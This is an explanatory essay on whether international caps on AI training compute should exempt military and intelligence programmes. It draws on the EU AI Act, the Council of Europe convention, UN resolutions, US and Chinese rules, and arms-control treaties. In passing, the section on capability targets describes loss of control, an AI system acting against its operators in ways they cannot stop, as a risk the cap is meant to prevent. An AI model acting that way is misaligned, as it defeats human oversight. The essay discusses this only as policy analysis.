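# Military and intelligence exemptions from international limits on AI training

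## What is a training cap, and what would a military exemption take out of it?

A training cap is a rule forbidding any AI training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have proposed international caps since 2023 to stop anyone from building AI with dangerous abilities, but none is in force. A military exemption is a clause that frees defence or intelligence activity from a rule. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both contain such exemptions, though neither caps training, and governments negotiating a cap could use them as a model. It is an open question whether states would refuse to sign a cap without an exemption. How much protection an exemption would remove depends on what the cap is for and how the clause is worded.

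### What a cap counts

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It begins as a huge collection of random numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model guesses how stretches of text continue, and after each batch of guesses the training program adjusts the weights so that the next guesses are slightly better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that results. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the program strengthens whatever led to good results. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve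 science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

Both stages consist of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates the FLOP needed for pretraining as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For each token, each weight requires about two operations to make a guess and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 25,000 H100s about 46 days at full speed, but a few months in practice because chips rarely reach full speed.

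*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (August 2025) about 5 × 10²⁴. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in the dataset of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

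Estimates for the newest models conflict because developers usually keep these figures secret. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). His statement doesn't rule out larger runs for the other models. In a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov used a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, and guessed that Anthropic's next big run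 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, though they fit what the company has disclosed.

Existing laws already use compute thresholds to impose extra duties on developers. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in EU law and 10²⁶ in California and New York. A training cap would instead make it illegal to train above the limit.

### Why limit computation, when the fear is of an ability?

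The reason to limit the size of a training run is that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Otherwise, a treaty could in principle forbid models that can design a pathogen or escape their operators' control, whatever the size of the run. Scher and colleagues say they set their proposed limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous abilities. When OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the remark and adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came after pretraining.

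Testing the finished model instead of capping its training would come too late if the model is dangerous from the moment it exists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, also found that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive.

Computation is easier to police. A large run needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips from a few suppliers, and outsiders can count chips. More computation also tends to bring more ability, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. These laws describe past data, and no theory guarantees that they will continue to hold, which is why many of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed treat computation as a first filter for risk. A cap turns that rough filter into a prohibition, so it will forbid some harmless models and may let through some dangerous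 ones.

Pachocki has proposed that developers instead agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied using OpenAI's own figures. GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss alone could have stopped the weaker model and passed the stronger one (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think such a limit would do good, though less than other proposals, partly because developers could game it (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). It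 has another drawback in a treaty that covers armies, because inspectors need access to the model itself to measure loss, and a defence ministry would be more reluctant to grant that than to disclose how many chips it has.

The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 also matters for how to write a cap in FLOP. Experts disagree about whether to count only pretraining or reinforcement learning as well. If the cap counted only pretraining, developers could put unlimited computation into reinforcement learning, so the sensible reading of "training run" includes both.

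### A fixed cap loosens every year

Even a cap that counts everything becomes less restrictive over time. With better algorithms and data, a developer needs less computation to reach a given ability or, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, can reach a greater ability with the same computation. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run at a cap of *C* FLOP produces what would have taken *C* × *gᵗ* FLOP at signing. With *g* = 3, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would after three years permit models that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signing.

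The value of *g* is uncertain. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed about threefold, so that a model as good as Fable 5 would now take 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't measure *g* directly, because larger training runs also lower the loss. A forum commentator in *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the loss fell faster because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, part of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up.

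A cap would not necessarily slow the research behind these gains. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 pretraining innovations in LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimates the computation that went into developing each, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, as AI makes research more productive. He still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and the production of training data consume so much of it.

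Many algorithmic innovations help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Developers under a low cap would miss part of such a gain, while a defence or intelligence training programme exempt from the cap would get all of it. The exempt programme's lead over capped companies could therefore widen with each new method of this kind, even if it bought no more chips.

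Drafters can counter the loosening of the cap in two ways. They can lower the cap, and proposals for reviewing it range from once a year to every couple of months. They can also restrict the research that causes the loosening, as Scher and colleagues propose. An exemption that frees military laboratories from both the revised cap and the research rules weakens both remedies, because methods the laboratories discover may later leak to everyone else.

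### What the cap is meant to prevent

A cap's capability target is the dangerous ability or outcome the cap is meant to prevent. Three targets recur in the debate, and an exemption affects each differently.

**Loss of control** means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they can no longer stop or reverse. Scher and colleagues give this as the main reason for their treaty. They argue that humanity could probably survive the other dangers of advanced AI, but not a system able to disempower it permanently. Experts disagree about how likely or how near such a system is. Loss of control could begin in any laboratory, regardless of who owns it.

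**Misuse** means people deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The risk depends heavily on who can use the model, so a ministry that tightly restricts access presents a different risk from a company that sells access to millions of customers.

The third target is **one state's decisive advantage** over the others, meaning an AI capability that lets it overpower or coerce rivals who have no comparable capability. Scher and colleagues mention AI that undermines nuclear deterrence and so gives a state a reason to strike first. A cap with this target applies mainly to military programmes, so exempting them would defeat most of its purpose.

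A single numerical cap can cover all three targets, so governments may sign it for different reasons. If they do, they will disagree about how much an exemption weakens it.

### Four kinds of exemption, and one run

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP looks the same on the chips whether the customer is a bank or an air force, and much of a cap's appeal is that enforcing it doesn't require knowing what the run is for. Most exemptions would require knowing this. An exemption can apply to an actor, a purpose or an activity, or only to inspection, and applying each kind to the same case shows how they differ.

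Under a training cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a company might sign a contract with its country's defence ministry to train a general-purpose model with ten times that much compute. The company's staff would train the model in the company's own data centre, and the ministry would use it to plan operations and find flaws in an enemy's software.

An exemption by actor frees named bodies, such as the armed forces and the intelligence services, from the cap. The company is neither, so on the plain wording the run is illegal. The ministry could get round this fairly easily by pressing for wording that covers contractors, or by leasing the data centre and putting its own officers formally in charge of the same engineers and chips.

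An exemption by purpose covers any training that serves national security, no matter who does it, so it would permit this run. The ministry would probably decide what national security requires. A general-purpose model that can plan operations can also write commercial software, so the company may want to keep a copy and sell access to it. A clause that required an *exclusively* military purpose would forbid the sale, but the model would still exist. If the clause left out "exclusively", other companies would have good reason to seek defence contracts of their own. This movement of forbidden civilian training into exempt programmes is called displacement.

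If the exemption covers only one activity, the use of models, training stays under the cap and the run is forbidden, but the ministry may put any lawfully trained model to any military use. This arrangement is weakest for reinforcement learning, because a model trained this way spends much of its time carrying out tasks, as it would in ordinary use. Unless the treaty counts every process that changes the weights as training, the ministry could take a model that the company had pretrained within the limit, keep training it, and describe the work as use.

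An inspection exemption leaves the programme bound by the limit but keeps inspectors out of it. The run is illegal here too, and on paper the treaty is a full-coverage cap, binding governments' own programmes as well as companies. Whether anyone would discover the run depends on where it happens. If the exemption covers only military sites, inspectors could still enter the company's data centre, but if the company moved the chips to an air base, other governments would have to rely on their own spies and satellites. Such a clause gives a state that means to comply only secrecy, but gives one that means to cheat nearly as much as an exemption by purpose would. Rivals may be unable to tell which kind of state they are dealing with.

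## What do existing AI laws and agreements exempt?

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI products sold or used in the European Union, has the most detailed military exemption in existing AI law. The Council of Europe's AI convention has separate clauses for national security and defence, and the United Nations' new AI bodies deal only with non-military AI. None of these texts caps training, but a government that wanted a programme exempted from a cap could still cite them. It therefore matters what each one exempts and whether its drafters had any choice about the exemption.

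### The exemption in the EU AI Act

*Article 2 Scope*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the article defining the Act's scope as adopted in 2024. This text predates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how its rules take effect. Article 2(3) preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. It exempts AI systems that people sell, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the activity. The exemption also covers systems that are not on the EU market, if people in the EU use only their output and only for those purposes. A European ministry could therefore buy intelligence analysis from a company abroad without either having duties under the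 Act.

The exemption is broader than the word "exclusively" suggests. It depends on what a particular person is doing with a system, so an army can use a general-purpose system for military purposes outside the Act, even though almost all such systems also have civilian uses. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Recital 24*, a company that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but an army that buys the system may use it for military purposes without complying. (A recital is part of a regulation's preamble, which guides courts in reading the articles but creates no duties of its own.) The same is true when an army uses a product made for civilians, whether or not it modifies the product.

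If somebody uses a military system for a civilian or police purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies, and that user must make sure the system complies.

Bringing a system back into scope this way works because companies can meet most of the Act's duties after building the system. A company that built a system for an air force and now wants to sell it to hospitals can first write the missing documentation and run the missing tests. But if a company had trained a model above a training cap for a defence ministry, it could not bring the training run under the limit afterwards. Inspectors could only demand that the company keep the model away from civilian customers or delete its weights. Drafters who borrowed the EU wording would have to add a rule requiring one or the other.

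*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024), a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, concludes that developers who supply both security agencies and other public bodies will have to build at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The recital does not require this, since a single compliant system may serve both customers. A developer needs a second version only if the agency wants something the Act forbids or makes expensive.

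Vogiatzoglou also argues that few companies will build systems solely for national security to escape the Act, because doing so might not be profitable. This may well be right, because the Act's exemption saves a developer some compliance costs. Under a cap, however, an exempt contract would let a developer exceed the limit, which is worth far more than those savings, so concerns about profit would probably not stop developers from moving training into exempt contracts.

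### Does the exemption cover general-purpose models?

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot with its interface. A general-purpose model is the trained network inside it, and the same model can be used in many products. Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

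The military exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act mentions only "AI systems", while two nearby paragraphs, on scientific research and on development before release, mention "AI systems or AI models". The omission of models from the military exemption therefore looks deliberate. The natural reading is that a company selling a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties as a model provider even if an army is among its customers.

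The EU AI Act doesn't settle whether a provider's duties apply to a model it supplies only to defence ministries or intelligence services. The opening words of Article 2(3), on member states' powers over national security, are not limited to AI systems and cover any entity that a state entrusts with national security tasks. An intelligence service could therefore argue that they exempt its contractor's model. The argument is weaker for an ordinary defence ministry, because the words refer to national security, not defence. The EU's Court of Justice also reads security exceptions strictly, as Vogiatzoglou notes, which favours keeping the provider's duties in place.

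A ministry that trains a model for its own use doesn't need the exemption in Article 2(3). The Act's duties fall on providers who place models on the market, which means supplying them in the course of commercial activity, and a ministry that keeps its model in-house doesn't do this. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release, both civilian and military. The main qualification is that a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the 10²⁵ threshold. Otherwise the Act places few limits on training itself, even for companies. Article 2(3) is therefore a weak precedent for military exemptions from a training cap, because EU governments weren't deciding whether their armies could train models that companies could not.

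### How much of the exemption did EU law require?

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act bases the national security exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU has only the powers its treaties give it, so it could not have applied the Act to Europe's intelligence services as it did to companies.

For military and defence purposes, the recital cites the same article and adds that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in military activities. A training cap agreed between states would itself be public international law, so on this point the recital supports regulating military AI by treaty more than leaving it unregulated.

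The exemption also grew during the negotiations. The European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In its position of December 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added defence and national security, as well as wording that covers any type of entity. The European Parliament had not asked for these additions. According to Vogiatzoglou, the final text dates from the last stages of the talks between the three institutions.

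Vogiatzoglou sees the clause as part of a long dispute between member states and the Court of Justice. In 2020, in a case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the court held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity. EU law applies if a state requires private companies to help, for example by retaining customers' data. In 2021, member states tried to write a broad exemption for both public and private bodies into a draft privacy regulation, and almost the same words then appeared in the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou thinks the clause arguably conflicts with the court's case law, which would take precedence.

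If EU law required the exemption only for work that security agencies do themselves, then governments chose to extend it to work that companies do for them. Under a training cap, training would move into exempt projects through this contract work, because frontier developers are companies. A cap could exempt an intelligence service's own laboratory without exempting its contractors, and the limits of EU power are no argument against doing so.

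Vogiatzoglou lists several civil society groups that have criticized the clause for other reasons, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They fear that governments will invoke national security to use AI that interferes with human rights in areas such as border management. Member states have no common definition of national security, and the court's definition overlaps with its definition of public security, which the Act does cover. Both definitions refer to threats to the fundamental interests of society. The court distinguishes them by how serious and specific the threat is, which a developer can hardly judge while building a product. Vogiatzoglou also cites the Pegasus spyware scandal, in which governments invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight.

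These critics are defending rights, and most of their case has little to do with a training cap, but their worry about labels applies to a cap too. A government that can decide for itself what counts as national security can widen an exemption without amending the law or agreement that contains it, and a cap would give it a stronger motive to do so.

Other laws still give European citizens some protection where the exemption applies. If an intelligence service builds a system on personal data that internet providers originally collected, EU data protection law still applies, as Vogiatzoglou explains. AI developed with money from EU security research schemes must also follow EU law. By contrast, if an international agreement exempted a training programme from its limits, no other international rule would limit how much computation the state could use.

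### Three separate clauses in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to make sure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may choose how to address the risks. Article 3 contains three clauses with different origins, which commentators often refer to together as the convention's "national security exemption".

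Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence entirely. The drafters had no real choice, because Article 1(d) of the Council's 1949 statute puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. Western European governments had assigned defence to other bodies, above all NATO, founded the same year.

The statute contains no such limit for national security. The organisation's European Convention on Human Rights applies to intelligence services too. It allows governments to restrict certain rights for national security, but the European Court of Human Rights can review whether they went too far. Vogiatzoglou therefore finds the new exemption particularly hard to justify and attributes it to governments' wish for more discretion.

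Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the AI convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This wording is looser than the EU's in that it omits "exclusively". The exemption is optional, so a state may still apply the convention to its intelligence services. Exempt activities must be consistent with applicable international law, including human rights law, and must respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. The official explanatory report refers to states' existing obligations under treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

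The condition gives human rights some protection, because human rights treaties exist and courts apply at least one of them. The same condition would achieve almost nothing in a training cap, because international law doesn't currently limit the size of training runs. An intelligence service could train a model of any size and still meet the condition. To have a similar effect, a cap's exemption would need its own minimum rules, for example on securing the model's weights.

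The remaining clause, Article 3(3), exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It resembles the AI Act's exemption for development before release and benefits companies and universities as much as armies. The clause was a reasonable choice for a treaty about how AI affects people, since a model that nobody uses rarely violates anyone's rights. But a cap on training with the same clause would permit nearly every run it was meant to forbid, including civilian ones, because training a frontier model is research and development on a system not yet in use.

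The convention is not yet in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to a Council of Europe notice. The EU ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but doesn't count towards the three member states. No other ratification was listed as of mid-October in the log of changes in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Given the waiting period, the convention can hardly take effect before early 2027. Many more parties have signed it than ratified it. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the signatories include non-European countries such as Canada, Israel and Japan.

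Even with three generous exemptions, the convention had one ratification about two years after it opened for signature. It is therefore not an example of security exemptions bringing a binding AI treaty into force quickly. This doesn't prove that exemptions fail to attract states, since ratification is often slow and the treaty might have had fewer signatories without them.

The EU also declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, though other EU laws may contribute. The Act doesn't cover a company that builds a system exclusively for an intelligence service, so the EU's main means of applying the convention to companies excludes that company. A training cap could have the same gap if countries enforced it through national laws that already exempt security work.

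### The United Nations and the "non-military domain"

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States drafted the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China drafted the second, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both cover only AI systems in the "non-military domain". In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the non-military domain.

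The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, has no mandate to discuss military uses of AI. At that meeting, the UN Secretary-General called for a global system of governance that would shape AI for the good of humanity, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The UN phrase refers to the military but, unlike the European exemptions, not to national security, so the panel's field of study arguably includes a civilian intelligence service that trains a large model. Governments would probably dispute this, and the panel has no power to demand information from them.

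No UN rule required the General Assembly to exclude military AI. Article 11 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to consider disarmament and the regulation of armaments, and it does so every year in a dedicated committee. In December 2024 it adopted a separate resolution on AI in the military domain. Government experts have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Member states have therefore divided AI between forums rather than barred the UN from considering its military uses.

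The division leaves a gap for general-purpose models that a defence ministry is still training, which a training cap would apply to. Diplomats in the military forums talk mostly about weapons and how commanders use AI, and a model in training is not yet a weapon or used by commanders. The scientific panel could study the dangers of a model that a company was training, but not an army's. A cap negotiated within the existing UN structure would need a new mandate or a joint one, which the Assembly could grant by passing another resolution.

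### Domestic rules in the United States and China

American rules often leave out government programmes because they apply only to companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government, but the government's own laboratories had no such duty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, an archive of AI rules, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 also addresses companies, asking AI developers to give the government early access to their models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

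California's law on frontier models requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks, but its definition of such a risk explicitly excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Even without this exemption, California could not have regulated the Pentagon's own laboratories, because the US constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations. However, the exemption also affects which dangers a private developer has to consider when the government is its customer.

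US security agencies have had their own AI rules. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that applied mainly to government (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*). A framework published with it prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for others. On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced the memorandum with one that instructs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to an analysis from Fudan University (2026). This shows a risk in one possible compromise, in which states exempt their security programmes from a cap and promise to restrain them internally. A president can withdraw such a promise by signing a new memorandum, and other governments would have no legal ground for complaint.

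China's rules also leave out military AI. The measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 apply to services offered to the public in China. They do not cover companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public, or an army that trains a model for its own use. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party and state body that commands the armed forces. American presidents have similarly used memoranda to assign the military to a separate rule-maker.

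In both countries, the exemptions depend mainly on who is acting or whether the public can use the product. They provide little evidence of how either government would respond to an international cap, because legislators writing rules for consumer services had no particular reason to include the army, and a state can always instruct its own forces by other means.

### The White House Accord

The newest American agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came out of a meeting between Trump and the heads of AI companies on September 29, 2026. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord concerns AI in general. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

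Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

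These duties belong to companies. The text, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. None of the four layers applies to a model that a defence or intelligence agency trains with its own staff. Trump signed as the companies' counterpart and made no matching commitment for the government's programmes. Although the CIA has no duties under this arrangement, Trump named it, along with the FBI and the Justice Department, as an agency that would catch offenders when he spoke to reporters about harmful uses of AI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

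The four layers apply to a company's models, with no stated exception for military customers, so they seem to cover work that the six companies do for the government. On that reading, a signatory training a model for the Pentagon should apply the same controls and let an auditor check them, although an auditor without a security clearance could hardly do so. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts contractors whenever the purpose of their work is exclusively military.

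The Accord creates no legal duty, however, so a company that gave its military work lighter treatment would break only a promise. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into legislation, and Congress would then have to decide whether contractors are still covered.

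### Do these precedents carry over to a training cap?

Some of the exemptions exist because the institutions lack authority in these areas. The EU has no authority over its members' national security, and the Council of Europe has none over defence. Neither limit would apply to a new treaty negotiated directly between states, because states can agree to bind their own armed forces. The EU's limit would matter only if the EU itself joined a treaty capping AI training, as it joined the AI convention. Its ratification would probably not bind French or Polish intelligence programmes, so France and Poland would have to join as well.

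Governments chose the other exemptions freely, so those are better evidence of what they want. They did not have to exempt private contractors in the AI Act, add a national security clause to the convention or keep the UN's new bodies out of military affairs. If negotiators seek a cap on all AI training, many of the same ministries will probably ask for similar exemptions.

But these governments gave up little by exempting one another. If a neighbouring country's army skips a human rights assessment, that country's citizens may suffer, but other countries are no less secure. Under a cap on AI training, a government that obtained an exemption for itself would also have to accept one for its rivals, who could use it to build the model the cap was meant to prevent. None of the AI texts involved this trade-off, but arms control treaties do because they regulate armed forces.

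The existing texts are more likely to influence the first draft of a cap on AI training than to decide the final agreement. Diplomats like to start from language that governments have already accepted, and Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act is the most complete wording available. Anyone who wanted to narrow that wording would have to raise the issue of contractors early. The research clauses need the same attention, because they don't mention the military and a negotiator looking for security exemptions could easily miss them.

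## Have states accepted limits on their own military programmes before?

Governments have often accepted limits on their own armed forces, even on weapons they valued highly, such as long-range nuclear missiles. They have also written treaties that limit a mostly civilian activity but exempt its military part. A cap on AI training resembles both kinds of agreement, because companies do most frontier training, just as civilians burn most fossil fuel, but a trained model can also be a military asset like a missile. Negotiators who start from arms control will expect a cap to bind armies, while those who start from environmental or trade rules may expect a military exemption.

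### Treaties that limit weapons

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 nuclear missiles and bombers, carrying up to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. Neither treaty exempted programmes that a government considered vital to national security, because such an exemption would have covered every weapon the treaties limited. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares eight earlier agreements with a limit on training compute and describes START as perhaps the closest match. New START expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

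A training cap would forbid models that nobody has built yet, and arms control treaties have set similar limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, which ruled out larger ships that admirals wanted. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, including future designs. Both treaties ended after a party came to see the limit as a handicap. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller states.

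The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, for armies as well as civilian laboratories. Under Article I, parties may never develop, produce or stockpile biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. Armies may still work on vaccines and detectors, but a small sample of a pathogen is as useful for attack research as for defence. The convention has no inspectors to check how such samples are used, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme in breach of it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, partly to protect the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies. A cap on AI training that let armies train large models for "defensive" purposes would have a similar weakness, because a model that finds software flaws so they can be repaired can also find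 them for an attacker.

States that accepted limits on their armed forces usually kept a right to withdraw rather than an exemption. The ABM Treaty, START and the Biological Weapons Convention all let a party withdraw, after three or six months' notice, if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Rivals can accept such a clause more easily than an exemption because they are warned before the limit ends. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

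### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how a conference of experts that year laid the technical groundwork. The experts concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

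American officials at first asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union proposed three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *World test ban chronology*. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that he might accept two or three. By then the United States was asking for eight to ten, and in February 1963 it lowered its request to seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev refused a new offer that the American and British ambassadors made in April. The press believed it was for 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

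If the press was right, the two sides were by then little more than one inspection a year apart, so the number is unlikely to have been the only obstacle. They also disagreed about how the inspections would work. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither side's figure came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position". In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to the limit itself, arguing that the United States needed to test in all environments to stay superior, and conservative senators wanted a system that nobody could cheat.

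The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, with no exception for the military. The negotiators eventually left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. They finished the text after 12 days of talks in Moscow. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the treaty once the White House had accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring.

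The treaty did a great deal to reduce radioactive fallout even though it allowed underground tests, because these release little of it. France and China, however, went on testing in the atmosphere. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, all of them underground, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making such tests routine. Similarly, a training cap that exempted whatever inspectors couldn't check might reduce misuse of models that companies sell to the public but do little about a dangerous model in a military laboratory.

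### Treaties that spare the military

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to build any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets such a state remove material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, in practice as submarine fuel. The state must inform the agency and make clear that the material won't go into weapons and isn't covered by a promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which inspection stops. The state must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, but the agency has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it. Inspection resumes when the material returns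 to peaceful use.

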